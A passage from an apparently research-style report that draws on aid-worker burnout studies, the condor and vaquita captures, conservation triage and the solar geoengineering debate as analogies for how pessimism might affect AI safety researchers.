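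In their analysis, negative beliefs about oneself and the world accounted for the links with post-traumatic stress and depression. This might mean moral conflict harms people by changing what they believe. But Dewar and colleagues questioned everyone only once, and their measure asked whether people were "disturbed" by wrongdoing, so it partly measured distress. The negative beliefs included self-blame and distrust of others, but not the belief that aid is useless.

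*Moral Injury in Gaza* (Irfan, Abu Alamrain and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 140 health workers in Gaza, conducted between November 2024 and June 2025. Most were young, unpaid volunteers, and many were medical students. About 76% had seen others violate their moral code, and 47% had suffered directly from such a violation. Only 28% said they had violated it themselves.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the workers' agreement averaged 3.3 for the statement that they had lost faith in humanity and 2.0 for the statement that they did not deserve a good life. They were more disillusioned with other people than ashamed of themselves. An AI safety researcher who thinks governments and companies are behaving recklessly could feel similarly, though her daily work isn't comparable to theirs.

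Qudaih, Abu Daqqa and colleagues (2025), in *Displacement, personal loss, and psychological strain among physicians and nurses*, surveyed doctors and nurses in Gaza in December 2023 and January 2024. Of the 35 who completed a questionnaire about their working lives, 17 got a high level of satisfaction from helping people, 13 had high burnout and 13 had high stress from exposure to other people's trauma. The satisfied people and the burnt-out people could be different individuals, so we can't conclude from these counts that meaningful work fails to prevent burnout. We also can't infer much about the rest of the workforce from 35 responses.

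The aid cuts of 2025 affected people differently, by ending work that many of them believed in. According to *Old threats anew*, the workforce of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) fell from about 13,600 in January 2025 to 241 by April 2026. *How the USAID funding freeze impacted the agency’s staff and partners* (Devex, 2025) describes an early survey of affected readers of Devex, a site that covers international development. More than three-quarters of respondents worried about the people who depended on aid, and 26% were considering leaving the sector.

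A later survey covered 574 former USAID Foreign Service officers, according to AFSA, the professional association for American diplomats. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that 60% had symptoms of psychological distress and 90% scored high on questions about betrayal and violated values. Some grieved for people who would suffer or die without the aid. But 80% had used more of their savings than planned, so the survey can't separate the effects of losing a mission from those of losing an income. The survey is the first stage of a longer study, which may show who recovers but has no measurements from before USAID closed.

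Hospital staff who give treatment they consider pointless may be the closest available comparison. *Perceived inappropriate treatments in intermediate care units* (Evrard, Nguyen Tan and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier intensive-care studies that linked such treatment with burnout. In *Ethical decision-making climate, moral distress, and intention to leave among ICU professionals*, 54% of the intensive-care nurses said they intended to leave. That study also cites earlier research in which nurses with more moral distress were more likely to have left a job or considered leaving.

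Nurses have many reasons to leave, so the 54% doesn't measure the effect of futility. Kasım and Oflaz point out in *Attitudes towards Futile Treatments, Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Job* (2023) that nurses have no say in treatment decisions, so they may feel powerless as well as futile. They may also believe the treatment is hurting the patient. An AI safety researcher with little hope of success usually chose her project and harms nobody by continuing, so futility might trouble her less. On the other hand, a nurse can expect some of her other patients to recover.

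None of the studies of aid workers reports how likely participants thought their work was to succeed. Some measured things that might overlap with this expectation.

| Study | Followed people over time? | Closest measure to expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Lopes Cardozo and colleagues | Yes | Motivation before the posting |
| Médecins Sans Frontières staff | Yes | Sense of coherence, which includes meaning |
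| Jachens and colleagues | No | Sense of personal accomplishment |
| Dewar and colleagues | No | Negative beliefs about oneself and the world |
| Irfan and colleagues | No | Loss of faith in humanity |
| Qudaih and colleagues | No | Satisfaction from helping |
| The Foreign Service Journal | Not yet | Grief for people who lost aid |

### Whether burnout comes from lost meaning or too much work

Practitioners often say that aid workers burn out because their work stops feeling meaningful. Tyan, a psychologist who worked with aid staff, argues this about Gaza in *Burnout in Humanitarian Work Isn’t About Workload. It’s About Meaning*. Tyan thinks people can endure long days and even danger while they believe their efforts matter, and that even simple tasks become a burden when the suffering continues whatever they do. If this is right, a high p(doom) could be very bad for AI safety researchers,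 but Tyan offers no data.

This claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence on exhaustion. In the survey by Jachens and colleagues, high effort was more strongly linked to exhaustion than low reward was, although they did not measure meaning itself. *Job Stress Among Humanitarian Aid Workers* (Jachens, 2018) describes interviews with 58 aid workers at another organisation, who considered their work motivating and meaningful but still reported being overloaded. Meaning may help people tolerate a heavy workload, but the workload evidently remains a problem.

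The claim is more plausible for the sense of accomplishment. Lopes Cardozo and colleagues analyzed that part of burnout using both chronic stress and motivation, and only motivation made a clear difference. Chronic stress predicted exhaustion, so Tyan and those who blame workload may be describing different parts of burnout. However, motivation is only a rough stand-in for meaning, and chronic stress covers much more than workload.

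Experts told Devex that burnout comes largely from organisational cultures in which workers don't feel supported, equipped and valued. Kaz de Jong, a mental health adviser at Médecins Sans Frontières, said that someone in South Sudan can see that they are doing good work but have a "lousy organization" around them. This fits the findings on chronic stress and harassment. It also fits the conservation survey, in which working conditions were much more strongly linked to distress than pessimism about nature was.

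One result in the survey by Jachens and colleagues does suggest that seeing the benefits of one's work might help. In the places with the most hardship and danger, 26% of staff were exhausted and 32% had a low sense of accomplishment. In the easiest places, the figures were 35% and 51%. Staff close to an emergency may find it easier to see whom they are helping.

There are other explanations, since effort-reward imbalance was also more common in the easier places, and exhausted staff may have moved there to recover. But if distance from results weakens people's sense of accomplishment, AI safety researchers may be especially affected, because nobody can show them a catastrophe they prevented.

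## Last-resort rescues and abandoned species in conservation

Conservationists trying to save the California condor and the vaquita porpoise had to choose between a risky rescue and probable extinction. In both cases, they held off capturing the last wild animals until they saw almost no chance of saving them in the wild. The condors recovered, but the vaquita rescue failed. Pessimism has also led people to give up on a species that was still alive.

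### The last wild condors

In 1980 the official estimate of the California condor population was 25. The recovery team's biologists were sure of only 13, according to Mills in *Last Chance for the California Condor?* They planned to catch some birds for breeding and leave the rest in the wild. But on 30 June 1980 a chick died while biologists were handling it, and California immediately revoked their permits.

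The programme later resumed. Then, in the winter of 1984–85, six adults died, 40% of the wild flock, leaving only one breeding pair (Alagona 2004, *Biography of a “Feathered Pig”*). According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2018), its managers had hoped to strengthen the wild flock with captive-bred birds, but now thought the flock unlikely to survive.

In December 1985 the agency announced that it would capture all six condors still in the wild. Its chief of wildlife research said their survival was too important "to be left to chance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Hopes to Seize All 6 Free Condors*. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group that had supported captive breeding since 1977, wanted to leave three birds free. It called the plan "biologically unsound" and sued. Biologists caught the last wild condor on Easter Sunday 1987, when the species was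 down to 27 birds.

### Who wanted the condor to die with dignity

Some opponents of capture preferred extinction to captivity. This view is often summed up as "death with dignity", a phrase Eliezer Yudkowsky later used as a slogan about AI. In Alagona's and Mills's accounts, that wording comes from supporters of capture. Noel Snyder, who led the recovery team, and his wife Helen used the phrase in a 2000 book to describe what unnamed environmentalists had wanted. Mills, who also supported captive breeding, wrote that opponents believed in a "right to die out with dignity".

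The closest match in an opponent's own words is a 1981 essay by Rich Stallcup, a Californian bird expert, which Heneman reprints in *The condor recovery debate, 30 years later*. Stallcup called the species "ecologically extinct" and wanted to tell the condor to fly for as long as it could and then "die with the dignity that has always been yours". Stanford University's *Conservation of the California Condor* reports that the nature writer Kenneth Brower thought that if the condor's time had come, it should go "unburdened by radio transmitters". The conservationist David Brower compared condors in zoos to "feathered pigs".

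Other opponents had not given up on the wild birds. Friends of the Earth (1982) argued that the condor's situation looked "much better" than people had been hearing and that further protection could make capture unnecessary. The ornithologist Dave DeSante told the San Diego Reader that the agencies should have removed the danger to the condors instead of taking the birds out of the wild.

Stallcup and the recovery team both expected the wild condors to die out, but they differed in what they valued and what they thought people could still achieve. Stallcup saw little value in a condor that couldn't fly free, while the team thought captive birds could restore the species.

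### Whether capturing the condors was a sound gamble

Nobody knew whether California condors would breed in captivity. By March 1987, none had ever mated or laid a fertile egg in a zoo, according to Sports Illustrated's *Last Chance for the Condor* (1987), and a reluctant supporter of the plan called it "an ecological crapshoot". But evidence from Andean condors, their closest living relatives, was encouraging. They had bred readily in three American centres, and one male had fathered several chicks despite never having seen another condor before mating.

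The prospects in the wild were much worse. If the six remaining birds had kept dying at 40% a year, on average fewer than one would have been alive after four years. That rate came from a small sample, one terrible winter, but the danger was not confined to one place. Poison had caused four of the 16 deaths between 1982 and 1986, apparently in separate incidents. Much of the birds' protected habitat was still suitable, and more wilderness would not have stopped them from eating poisoned carcasses.

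So the agency had little to lose by capturing the birds and a reasonable chance of success. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had denounced the capture programme, wrote with two colleagues in 1988 that improving conditions in the wild instead would also have been "a gigantic gamble".

The case for capturing all six wild condors instead of leaving three was less clear. Experienced wild birds might have taught captive-bred condors where to feed and nest. Without these teachers, keepers raised chicks with hand puppets that looked like adult condors and trained the chicks to fear people and power lines.

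The gamble worked. By 1992 there were 52 condors, and biologists began to release them. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026) counts 607 condors at the end of 2025, 392 of them wild. A later tally from BenitoLink (2026), a local news site, gives 596, with 381 in the wild.

DeSante's complaint still has some force. In 2025, 16 chicks left nests in the wild and 22 wild condors died, so the wild population would have shrunk if the programme had not released another 46 birds. Captivity saved the species but did not remove the main danger, which is lead poisoning, mostly from bullet fragments in carcasses. It has caused half of all deaths with a known cause since releases began.

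### The attempt to capture vaquitas

The vaquita, a small porpoise found only in the northern Gulf of California, declined from about 567 animals in 1997 to about 30 in 2016. The main cause is drowning in gillnets, including illegal nets for the totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder sells for very high prices in China. The population fell by 39% a year between 2011 and 2016, according to *A field effort to capture critically endangered vaquitas Phocoena sinus for protection* (Rojas-Bracho, Gulland and colleagues, 2019).

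In 2014 the international committee that advises Mexico on vaquitas considered capturing some but rejected the idea because they were hard to find, might die during capture and might not breed in captivity. Three years later the committee called capture "the only hope for the survival of the species in the short term". Most of its earlier objections still applied, but leaving vaquitas in the wild had become much riskier.

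The rescue began in October 2017 with 90 experts from nine countries and a budget of about $5 million. The team wanted to hold up to ten vaquitas until their habitat was free of gillnets. Rojas-Bracho and colleagues list seven things that nobody knew in advance:

- whether the team could find vaquitas
- whether it could catch them safely
- whether it could transport them
- whether they would adapt to enclosures
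- whether they would survive there for years
- whether they would breed
- whether people could later release them successfully

If each step independently had an 80% chance of working, the chance of all seven working would have been 21%. At 60% each, it would have been under 3%.

The first vaquita, a young female, became so distressed that the team released her after about four hours. The second, an adult female, seemed calm at first but deteriorated in a sea pen. Her heart stopped when the team tried to release her, and she died that night from muscle and heart damage caused by extreme stress. The team immediately stopped catching vaquitas, and an independent review panel agreed with the decision.

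### Why the two gambles turned out differently

| | California condor, 1985 | Vaquita, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals left in the wild | 6 | Fewer than 30 |
| Recent losses | 40% in one winter | 39% a year |
| Closest evidence from related species | Andean condors bred readily in zoos | Harbour porpoises usually survived capture but seldom bred in captivity |
| Experience of keeping the species | Years | Almost none |

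The vaquita attempt was less likely to succeed, but it was still defensible. The population had recently been losing about one animal a month, so the death of an adult female during the attempt was roughly as bad as another month of inaction, or somewhat worse because she was an adult female. One juvenile's distress was weak evidence about how other vaquitas would react, so trying again was reasonable. After both animals reacted badly, another attempt would have been much harder to justify.

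The condor programme had also lost an animal early on, but its supporters had a better reason to continue. The chick died during a field examination, and Mills pointed out that captive breeding did not depend on these, whereas the vaquita died from being caught and confined, which the rest of the plan required.

The main weakness of the vaquita rescue was its timing. Conservationists waited until the species was close to extinction, which made a risky rescue easier to justify but less likely to succeed. A 2015 plan would have tested each stage before the next, but the Mexican government asked the team to combine the stages into a single effort. Rojas-Bracho and colleagues argue that if the work had started when there were still hundreds of vaquitas, the team could have practised on young males and learned which stage caused the stress.

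The forecast behind the rescue was also too pessimistic. Vaquitas were projected to be extinct by 2021, according to Scientific American's *A Flicker of Hope for the World's Rarest Porpoise*. If the population had kept falling by 39% a year, fewer than one would have been left by 2025. ORCA's *Tiny calves bring cautious hope for the vaquita* reports a 67% probability that observers in the September 2025 survey saw between seven and ten different animals. Sea Shepherd, which helps run the surveys, says such figures are the minimum number seen, not estimates of the whole population.

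There is no newer count. *Report of the Campaign for Visual Observer Training and Photographing of Vaquita* (Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day training cruise in May 2026 that produced only three brief sightings in bad weather. The researchers plan another survey for spring 2027. The 2025 survey also found a female with a calf just over a year old, so vaquitas are still breeding.

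The surviving vaquitas may be better than average at avoiding nets. In 2017, the team saw some swim around and under its nets. If the team had caught ten animals and most had died, the species might have lost the group that kept it alive. The threshold argument supports taking risks when the safe option will probably fail, so it depends heavily on whether that forecast of failure is right.

The vaquita's future is still bleak. In October 2026, Mexico cut the area where it bans gillnets by about 86%, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026). The president said the change would help fishing communities, as Reuters' *Mexico shrinks protected area as world’s rarest porpoise battles extinction* (2026) reports.

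### The Romeo error

Conservationists can also be so pessimistic that they do too little. In 1998 the ornithologist Nigel Collar used the term "Romeo error" for giving a species up as extinct, stopping efforts to protect it and so helping to cause its extinction. The name refers to Shakespeare's play, in which Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead, and she kills herself when she finds him.

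His example was the Cebu flowerpecker, a small songbird from the Philippine island of Cebu. Ornithologists had considered it extinct since 1906, but Dutson, Magsalay and Timmins found it again in 1992, as they report in *The rediscovery of the Cebu Flowerpecker Dicaeum quadricolor* (1993). It was living in less than two square kilometres of damaged forest near Tabunan. Villagers were cutting the forest for firewood, and the paper warned that the forest could disappear within five years.

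By 2005, scientists estimated that 85 to 105 Cebu flowerpeckers were left, according to NRDC's *What the Eight Latest Bird Extinctions Can Tell Us*. But a government biologist told Philstar's *Cebu Flowerpecker already extinct?* (2016) that nobody had seen one in the Tabunan forest since 2001. Search for Lost Birds' *Cebu Flowerpecker* dates the last documented record to 1997. The species is still officially listed as critically endangered.

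Stuart Butchart, a bird conservation scientist, told NRDC that people could have saved much more of the Cebu flowerpecker's habitat if they had not given up on the bird. This is plausible, but we can't tell how much more they would have saved. The Tabunan forest was already inside a national park when villagers were clearing it. It was also home to at least four other kinds of bird found only on Cebu, so there were good reasons to protect it even without the flowerpecker. Weak enforcement and the need for firewood may have mattered more than the mistaken belief that the flowerpecker was extinct.

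Search for Lost Birds' *What happens when a lost bird is lost forever?* explains that officials now try to avoid giving up on living species by requiring exhaustive searches before they declare a species extinct. Searches cost money that could help species known to be alive. But giving up too early is especially hard to correct, because people who have stopped looking are unlikely to discover their mistake.

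### Choosing which species to help

Triage in conservation means deciding openly which species to help when there is not enough money for all of them. Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species*, point out that most ranking methods consider how endangered or valuable a species is but ignore what the work would cost and whether it would succeed. Their method gives each project a score:

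score = value × benefit × probability of success ÷ cost

Value is a weight for the importance of the species, based on factors such as how distinctive it is. Benefit is how much the project would raise the species' chance of survival if it worked. When every species has a value of 1, the score is the expected number of species saved per unit of money.

In an invented example, a frog has a 5% chance of surviving without help and a 95% chance if its rescue works, but the rescue has only a 5% chance of working. A bird has a 50% chance of surviving without help and a 90% chance if its project works, and the project has an 80% chance of working.

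| Project | Value | Benefit | Chance of success | Cost | Score per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog, expensive rescue | 1 | 0.9 | 5% | $2 million | 0.02 |
| Bird | 1 | 0.4 | 80% | $1 million | 0.32 |
| Frog, cheap rescue | 1 | 0.9 | 5% | $100,000 | 0.45 |

A low chance of success counts against a project, but a low cost or a large benefit can make up for it. If the frog's rescue has a 5% chance of working, saving the bird is a much better use of money when the frog's rescue costs $2 million, but a worse one when it costs $100,000.

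Famous species can score poorly under this method. The condor programme had cost $35 million by 2002, so even if success had been certain, it would have scored only about 0.03. It would have ranked below any project that raised the survival chances of an equally valued species by three percentage points for each $1 million. Capturing the last condors may therefore have been a poor way to prevent extinctions in general, even if it was a good gamble for condors. The biologist Frank Pitelka made a similar case in 1981, arguing that the money would do more good spent on many other endangered species.

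Giving more weight to famous or distinctive species can also reduce the number of species the method helps. When Joseph and colleagues applied it to 32 projects, the budget covered 16 if all species counted equally, but only 11 if projects were weighted by species value. New Zealand's government was the first to use the method, and New South Wales later applied it to 368 threatened species.

### Objections to triage

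Triage usually assumes a fixed budget, but people who donate to save a porpoise might not give the same money to save a frog. Rojas-Bracho and colleagues conclude that the vaquita rescue did not take funding from other conservation work and may have strengthened it by attracting attention. They helped run the rescue, so they may have judged its side effects generously. Even when a famous animal brings in new donations, governments still have to divide their budgets and staff among species.

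The scores also depend on guesses about the chance of success. These guesses can be self-fulfilling if officials withhold money from species with low scores. The vaquita's survival past 2021 shows that expert forecasts can be too gloomy. Agencies could reduce this risk by paying for cheap monitoring of low-scoring species and revising the scores as they learn more.

Some people object to giving up on any species, and a published ranking could give governments an excuse to abandon some. Briggs (2009) replies that programmes which assume every species can recover waste money and may therefore lose more species. A limited budget leaves some species without help whether or not the reasons are written down. Publishing the ranking at least lets people challenge it, although governments could still use it to justify a budget that is too small.

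Triage makes sense in conservation partly because people can lose one species and still save others. An AI safety researcher who sees human survival as all-or-nothing has no such fallback. She could still use the formula to compare research agendas, but she couldn't simply add up their scores, because that would count the same benefit twice when two agendas prevent the same catastrophe.

### Forgotten failures

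The main weakness of these case histories is that people remember famous rescues and forget failures. In 1987 Sports Illustrated listed five species that had come as close to extinction as the condor and survived, including the whooping crane and the Arabian oryx. A list of survivors doesn't show how many rescues were attempted, so it can't show how often they succeed. After the condor chick died, Mills likewise reassured readers that many reintroduction projects had begun with deaths and become "spectacular successes". He was right about the condor, but supporters of a project that later failed could have said the same.

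In 2004 experts recommended moving the last few baiji, a river dolphin from the Yangtze, to a protected reserve, but the species had disappeared by the time the work began, according to Rojas-Bracho and colleagues. A similar plan succeeded for finless porpoises from the same river. Between 1990 and 2004 conservationists moved 19 of them to a protected lake, where they grew into a breeding population of more than 60.

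Romeo errors are also easy to miss, because we usually discover one only when somebody finds the species alive. If people wrongly write off a species and it then dies out, their forecast will look correct. We therefore can't use famous cases to tell whether conservationists more often gamble too readily or give up too soon.

Triage programmes could provide better evidence because officials estimate each project's chance of success before work begins. If officials followed every project, including failures and the ones they decided not to fund, they could check how often species given a 5% chance survived.

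## Solar geoengineering research and doubts about emissions cuts

Solar geoengineering is a possible fallback for climate researchers who doubt that governments will cut emissions fast enough. It would most likely use sulphate particles, released high in the atmosphere, to reflect sunlight. The particles fall out within a year or two, and people would have to keep replacing them because the carbon dioxide that causes the warming would still be there. Pessimism about emissions helped start the field, but pessimistic climate experts are not generally keener on geoengineering than optimistic ones.

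### Crutzen's case for a fallback

The best-known argument for the research comes from Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer. *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006) begins with a dilemma about air pollution. Sulphate particles and other pollution were killing more than 500,000 people a year, but the sulphates also reflected sunlight and offset some of the warming, so governments that cleaned up the air would make the planet hotter.

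Crutzen thought cutting greenhouse gas emissions was by far the best solution, but he called attempts to do so "grossly unsuccessful". Stabilising carbon dioxide would require a 60–80% cut in emissions, but they had just risen by 2% in a year. He described the hope that cuts would make geoengineering unnecessary as "a pious wish", and argued that scientists should stop treating geoengineering research as taboo.

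According to *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering* (2012), the extra warming from cleaner air was Crutzen's main justification. But his two reasons are hard to separate, because cleaner air would be much less of a problem if greenhouse gas emissions were falling fast.

He estimated that one to two million tonnes of sulphur a year, at a cost of $25–50 billion, could offset the warming from cleaner air. He based this on the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which put about ten million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C the following year.

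Crutzen's pessimism about emissions cuts led him to recommend studying solar geoengineering before taking the risk of deploying it. He wanted computer models first, then small tests in the atmosphere, and deployment only if the benefits clearly outweighed the harms, in particular if the climate was warming rapidly. He recommended research first because he thought there was still time for it, whereas the condor and vaquita teams had little time to learn before they acted.

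### Objections before publication

Connor (2006) reported in The Independent that some scientists opposed publishing the essay because they feared it would encourage people to treat the symptoms of climate change instead of the causes. The journal printed the essay alongside six critical commentaries.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt wrote in *Geo-engineering in vogue…* (2006) that people who did not want to cut emissions often seized on geoengineering ideas. He accepted that the ideas deserved a fair hearing, but he compared them to a passenger's offer to steady a small boat with sensors and computers when the passenger rocking it could simply sit down.

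His biggest practical concern was that the particles would last only a couple of years while carbon dioxide kept building up, so people would need more and more sulphur and could not safely stop. Crutzen had written that they could stop at short notice and that the atmosphere would recover within a few years. Both can be right, because stopping a small programme early would do little harm, but stopping after decades of rising emissions would quickly bring on the warming that the particles had prevented.

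### How the research grew

Schmidt predicted that the proposals would not gain much traction. They haven't as a plan for action, but research grew quickly. In SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), a collection of reflections on Crutzen's essay, climate modeller Ben Kravitz says that when he entered the field in 2007, he could read every paper ever published on geoengineering in a couple of days. Lawrence and Crutzen (2017), in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification*, describe a decade of new publications, large national and international projects and assessment reports.

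Funding for solar geoengineering has also grown. *Could lessons from medical research ethics inform better conversations and governance* (2026) reports that British government agencies have announced £67 million in funding and that one for-profit company raised $60 million in 2025 alone. The company's investors expect a return, which research meant only to inform a future decision would not provide.

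This growth had other causes besides Crutzen's essay. Ina Möller, a political scientist, told SRM360 that interest was already rising in 2003 and 2004, when American and British research bodies and the US Defense Department organised workshops and reports. *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* links a jump in publications in 2008 to growing attention from campaigners and governments, though much of that attention went to a different idea, fertilising the oceans so that they absorb more carbon.

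Möller also describes a case where similar pessimism led to a different choice. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency judged major emissions cuts economically and politically unfeasible. It considered putting sulphur in the stratosphere, found the idea too uncertain, and concluded that adapting to a warmer climate was the best option. Doubts about emissions cuts gave the agency a reason to look for alternatives, but its choice depended on how it judged each one.

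Crutzen's doubts about emissions cuts have so far proved justified. Carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2025, more than 25% above their level when he wrote.

### Whether pessimists favour the fallback

We can't tell from one scientist's reasoning how pessimists in general respond. The best test is a survey in Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's *Climate experts’ views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change* (2019). It covered 723 people from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). About 70% had taken part in the UN climate negotiations, and the rest were scientists who had worked on IPCC reports.

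In *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg recounts the economists' surprise that people who worried most about climate damage, and had lost faith in emissions cuts, were less open to geoengineering than others. The economists had expected them to be the most open, but found that pattern only when they looked at people's fears for their own countries.

The table gives the differences in support, in percentage points, after adjusting for the other beliefs and for factors such as age and training.

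| Belief | Include geoengineering in climate talks | Spend more on research | Deploy it in a climate emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects very negative effects worldwide | 16 lower | 19 lower | 9 lower (weak evidence) |
| Expects very negative effects in own country | 11 higher | 25 higher | 11 higher |
| One point more confident in national emissions pledges (scale of 1–4) | 8 higher | 16 higher | 7 higher (could be chance) |

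These differences are large, given that 53% of those with an opinion favoured more research. But the first two rows have opposite signs. Added together, they imply that people who expect very bad effects both worldwide and at home are about as supportive as people who expect neither. They are 6 points more likely to support research and 5 points less likely to want geoengineering in the talks. The strongest opponents are those who expect a global disaster that largely spares their own country.

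People from poorer countries were more supportive, which explains part of the home-country result. After Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger adjusted for national income, the effect on support for research fell from 25 points to 18, and the effect on support for including geoengineering in the talks was no longer clear. General pessimism is unlikely to explain the home-country result, because support for research still rose with the projected loss when the economists replaced people's own fears with independent projections of each country's economic losses.

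The result on emissions pledges comes mainly from the negotiators. Each extra point of confidence raised negotiators' support for research by 21 points. Among scientists, the increase was 4 points, which could easily be chance. Negotiators who trust governments to keep their promises on emissions may also trust them to manage geoengineering. The scientists are the better comparison with AI safety researchers, and their responses show no clear sign that doubts about emissions cuts affect support for geoengineering in either direction. But the analysis included only about 130 scientists, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

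Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger tested whether the contrast between global and national fears arises because people think geoengineering would be harder to govern globally than at home. If so, the contrast should be sharper among people from well-governed countries, but the economists found no clear pattern of this kind.

Overall, scientists were much less enthusiastic about solar geoengineering than negotiators were. Only 31% of scientists wanted more research funding, compared with 64% of negotiators. But 52% of the scientists with an opinion would at least moderately favour large-scale deployment if it became too late to avoid a catastrophe by conventional means.

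Support is far lower when the question does not assume an emergency. *Expert Perceptions of the Viability and Importance of Solar Geoengineering* (2026) reports interviews with 63 climate experts in India and the United States, held in 2021, so opinions may have changed since. Of these experts, 44% supported deploying carbon dioxide removal, while 3% (two people) supported deploying solar geoengineering and 35% opposed it. Most IPCC authors surveyed a year after these interviews expected warming to pass 2°C, so low support for geoengineering is not a sign that experts expect emissions cuts to succeed.

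Pessimism may affect a few people more than it affects the average expert. A field can grow quickly if a small minority of scientists join it, especially if one of them has a Nobel Prize. To find out whether pessimism led scientists to switch to geoengineering, someone would have to compare the earlier forecasts of those who switched with the forecasts of those who did not.

### A general sense of doom

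The 2019 survey also puzzled Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote about it for the research group AI Impacts in *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022). He thought that people who expect severe damage and distrust current efforts should be more willing to consider other strategies. He guessed that experts start with an overall feeling about how bad the future will be and answer every question to match. If he is right, someone who feels doomed will say that the damage will be severe, emissions cuts will fail and geoengineering is a bad idea.

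Heninger thinks people should instead judge each question separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate the chance of disaster. To check whether they do this, he suggests asking experts about matters with no obvious connection, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If experts who are pessimistic about one also tend to be pessimistic about the other, a general sense of doom is probably influencing their answers.

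The home-country result counts against his guess. If one feeling determined every answer, experts who expected very bad effects in their own country should also have been more hostile to geoengineering, but they were more supportive. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Against a General Factor of Doom* suggested instead that experts who think current efforts are inadequate usually have a particular policy in mind. They see the expected damage as a reason to adopt that policy, and geoengineering competes with it. This fits the opposition to geoengineering among people who fear global damage, while people whose own country is in danger may feel they can't be so selective.

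Heninger suspects that AI safety researchers have the same habit. He lists three questions that are largely separate: how soon very capable AI will arrive, how hard it is to give an AI good values, and how hard it is to govern AI development. His impression is that people who are gloomy about one tend to be gloomy about all of them. He admits he has no good evidence for this. When he checked three pairs of questions in a survey of machine learning researchers, the answers did not look correlated, though few of those researchers work on safety.

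Automation dates and risk estimates were only weakly linked in the February 2026 leaders' survey, which gives his suspicion little support. This is just one pair of questions, though, and some correlation would be reasonable anyway, because the problem is harder to solve in less time.

Heninger's advice is useful to a pessimist choosing a research agenda, even if he is wrong about how experts think. Someone who puts the chance of solving alignment at 5% can't infer from that whether a fallback, such as halting AI development, has a 1% or a 30% chance of working. If her pessimism about alignment makes her pessimistic about the fallback too, she may dismiss the better option.

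### Whether a fallback weakens the main effort

Even a fallback that works could do harm if it made people try less hard at the main plan. This worry is often called moral hazard, a term from insurance. In 2009 the businessman Richard Branson said that with a geoengineering answer, that year's climate summit in Copenhagen "wouldn't be necessary" and people could carry on flying and driving, as Prospect reported. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) point out in *Green Moral Hazards* that the term doesn't fit every version of the worry, since people may simply take more risks when they feel safer.

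Those who favour research reply that it is prudent to consider every option, an argument that *Determining our climate policy future* sets out alongside the objections. How strong that reply is depends on the odds. Suppose the main effort has a probability p of success, and the fallback has a probability q of working if the main effort fails. The chance that at least one works is

p + (1 − p)q

If the existence of the fallback lowers p by an amount d, it is still worth having as long as

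d < (1 − p)q / (1 − q)

For a fallback with a 20% chance of working, this gives:

| Chance that the main effort succeeds | Largest loss to the main effort that the fallback can make up for |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 50% | 12.5 percentage points |
| 10% | All 10 percentage points |

Someone who is optimistic about emissions cuts should therefore worry a lot about moral hazard, the risk that geoengineering research will weaken efforts to make those cuts. A deep pessimist has little reason to worry, because they expect few cuts anyway. This difference in expectations may be why Crutzen and his critics disagreed even though they all preferred emissions cuts.

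But the calculation treats q as fixed, whereas solar geoengineering gets harder the longer emissions continue, as Schmidt pointed out. Weakening emissions cuts therefore also makes the fallback less likely to work, which gives even a pessimist a reason to protect those cuts.

Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of geoengineering makes people less willing to cut emissions. In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, participants in British focus groups said they would be more motivated to save energy if they saw governments and industry investing in geoengineering. This may be because the investment would convince them the problem was serious. But *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019) reports an American experiment in which some descriptions of geoengineering reduced support for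 emissions cuts.

Experts, too, may come to overrate a fallback after spending years on it. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?*, asked 253 climate researchers to imagine dividing the world's climate budget up to 2030. On average they gave 54% to cutting emissions, 28% to adaptation, 12% to carbon removal and 5% to methods such as solar geoengineering. Even among specialists in solar geoengineering and similar methods, 28% gave those methods nothing.

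The specialists gave emissions cuts 3 percentage points more of the money than other researchers did, with a margin of error from about 2 points less to 9 points more. Carbon removal specialists gave an estimated 4 points less, with a wider margin of error, so a real reduction is possible. Only adaptation experts clearly gave less, by 11 points. Adaptation is a much more respectable fallback than geoengineering, so people may feel freer to choose it over emissions cuts.

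Merk and colleagues note that percentages can't show whether a respondent would shrink the whole budget. About half the respondents worked at institutions in Germany, where the debate is unusually critical of geoengineering. Schmidt was worried about people looking for an excuse to do nothing, not about researchers.

The negotiators in the 2019 survey are closer to the decisions that matter. Those who rated emissions targets, adaptation and the other standard topics as more important were also more likely to want geoengineering in the talks, by about 41 percentage points for each extra point on a four-point scale. We would expect the opposite if they saw geoengineering as a substitute for these, although some people may simply rate everything as important.

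## What people in AI safety report about strain, output and leaving

The direct evidence on strain, output and leaving in AI safety is one small survey, arguments on internet forums and public statements by people who resigned. Nobody has surveyed thousands of AI safety researchers about their mental health or followed a group of them over time, as researchers have done with conservationists and aid workers. In the small survey, respondents reported trouble resting far more often than hopelessness. The people who resigned most publicly in autumn 2026 mainly blamed AI companies' behavior, not the difficulty of the problem.

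### A small survey of people in high-stakes work

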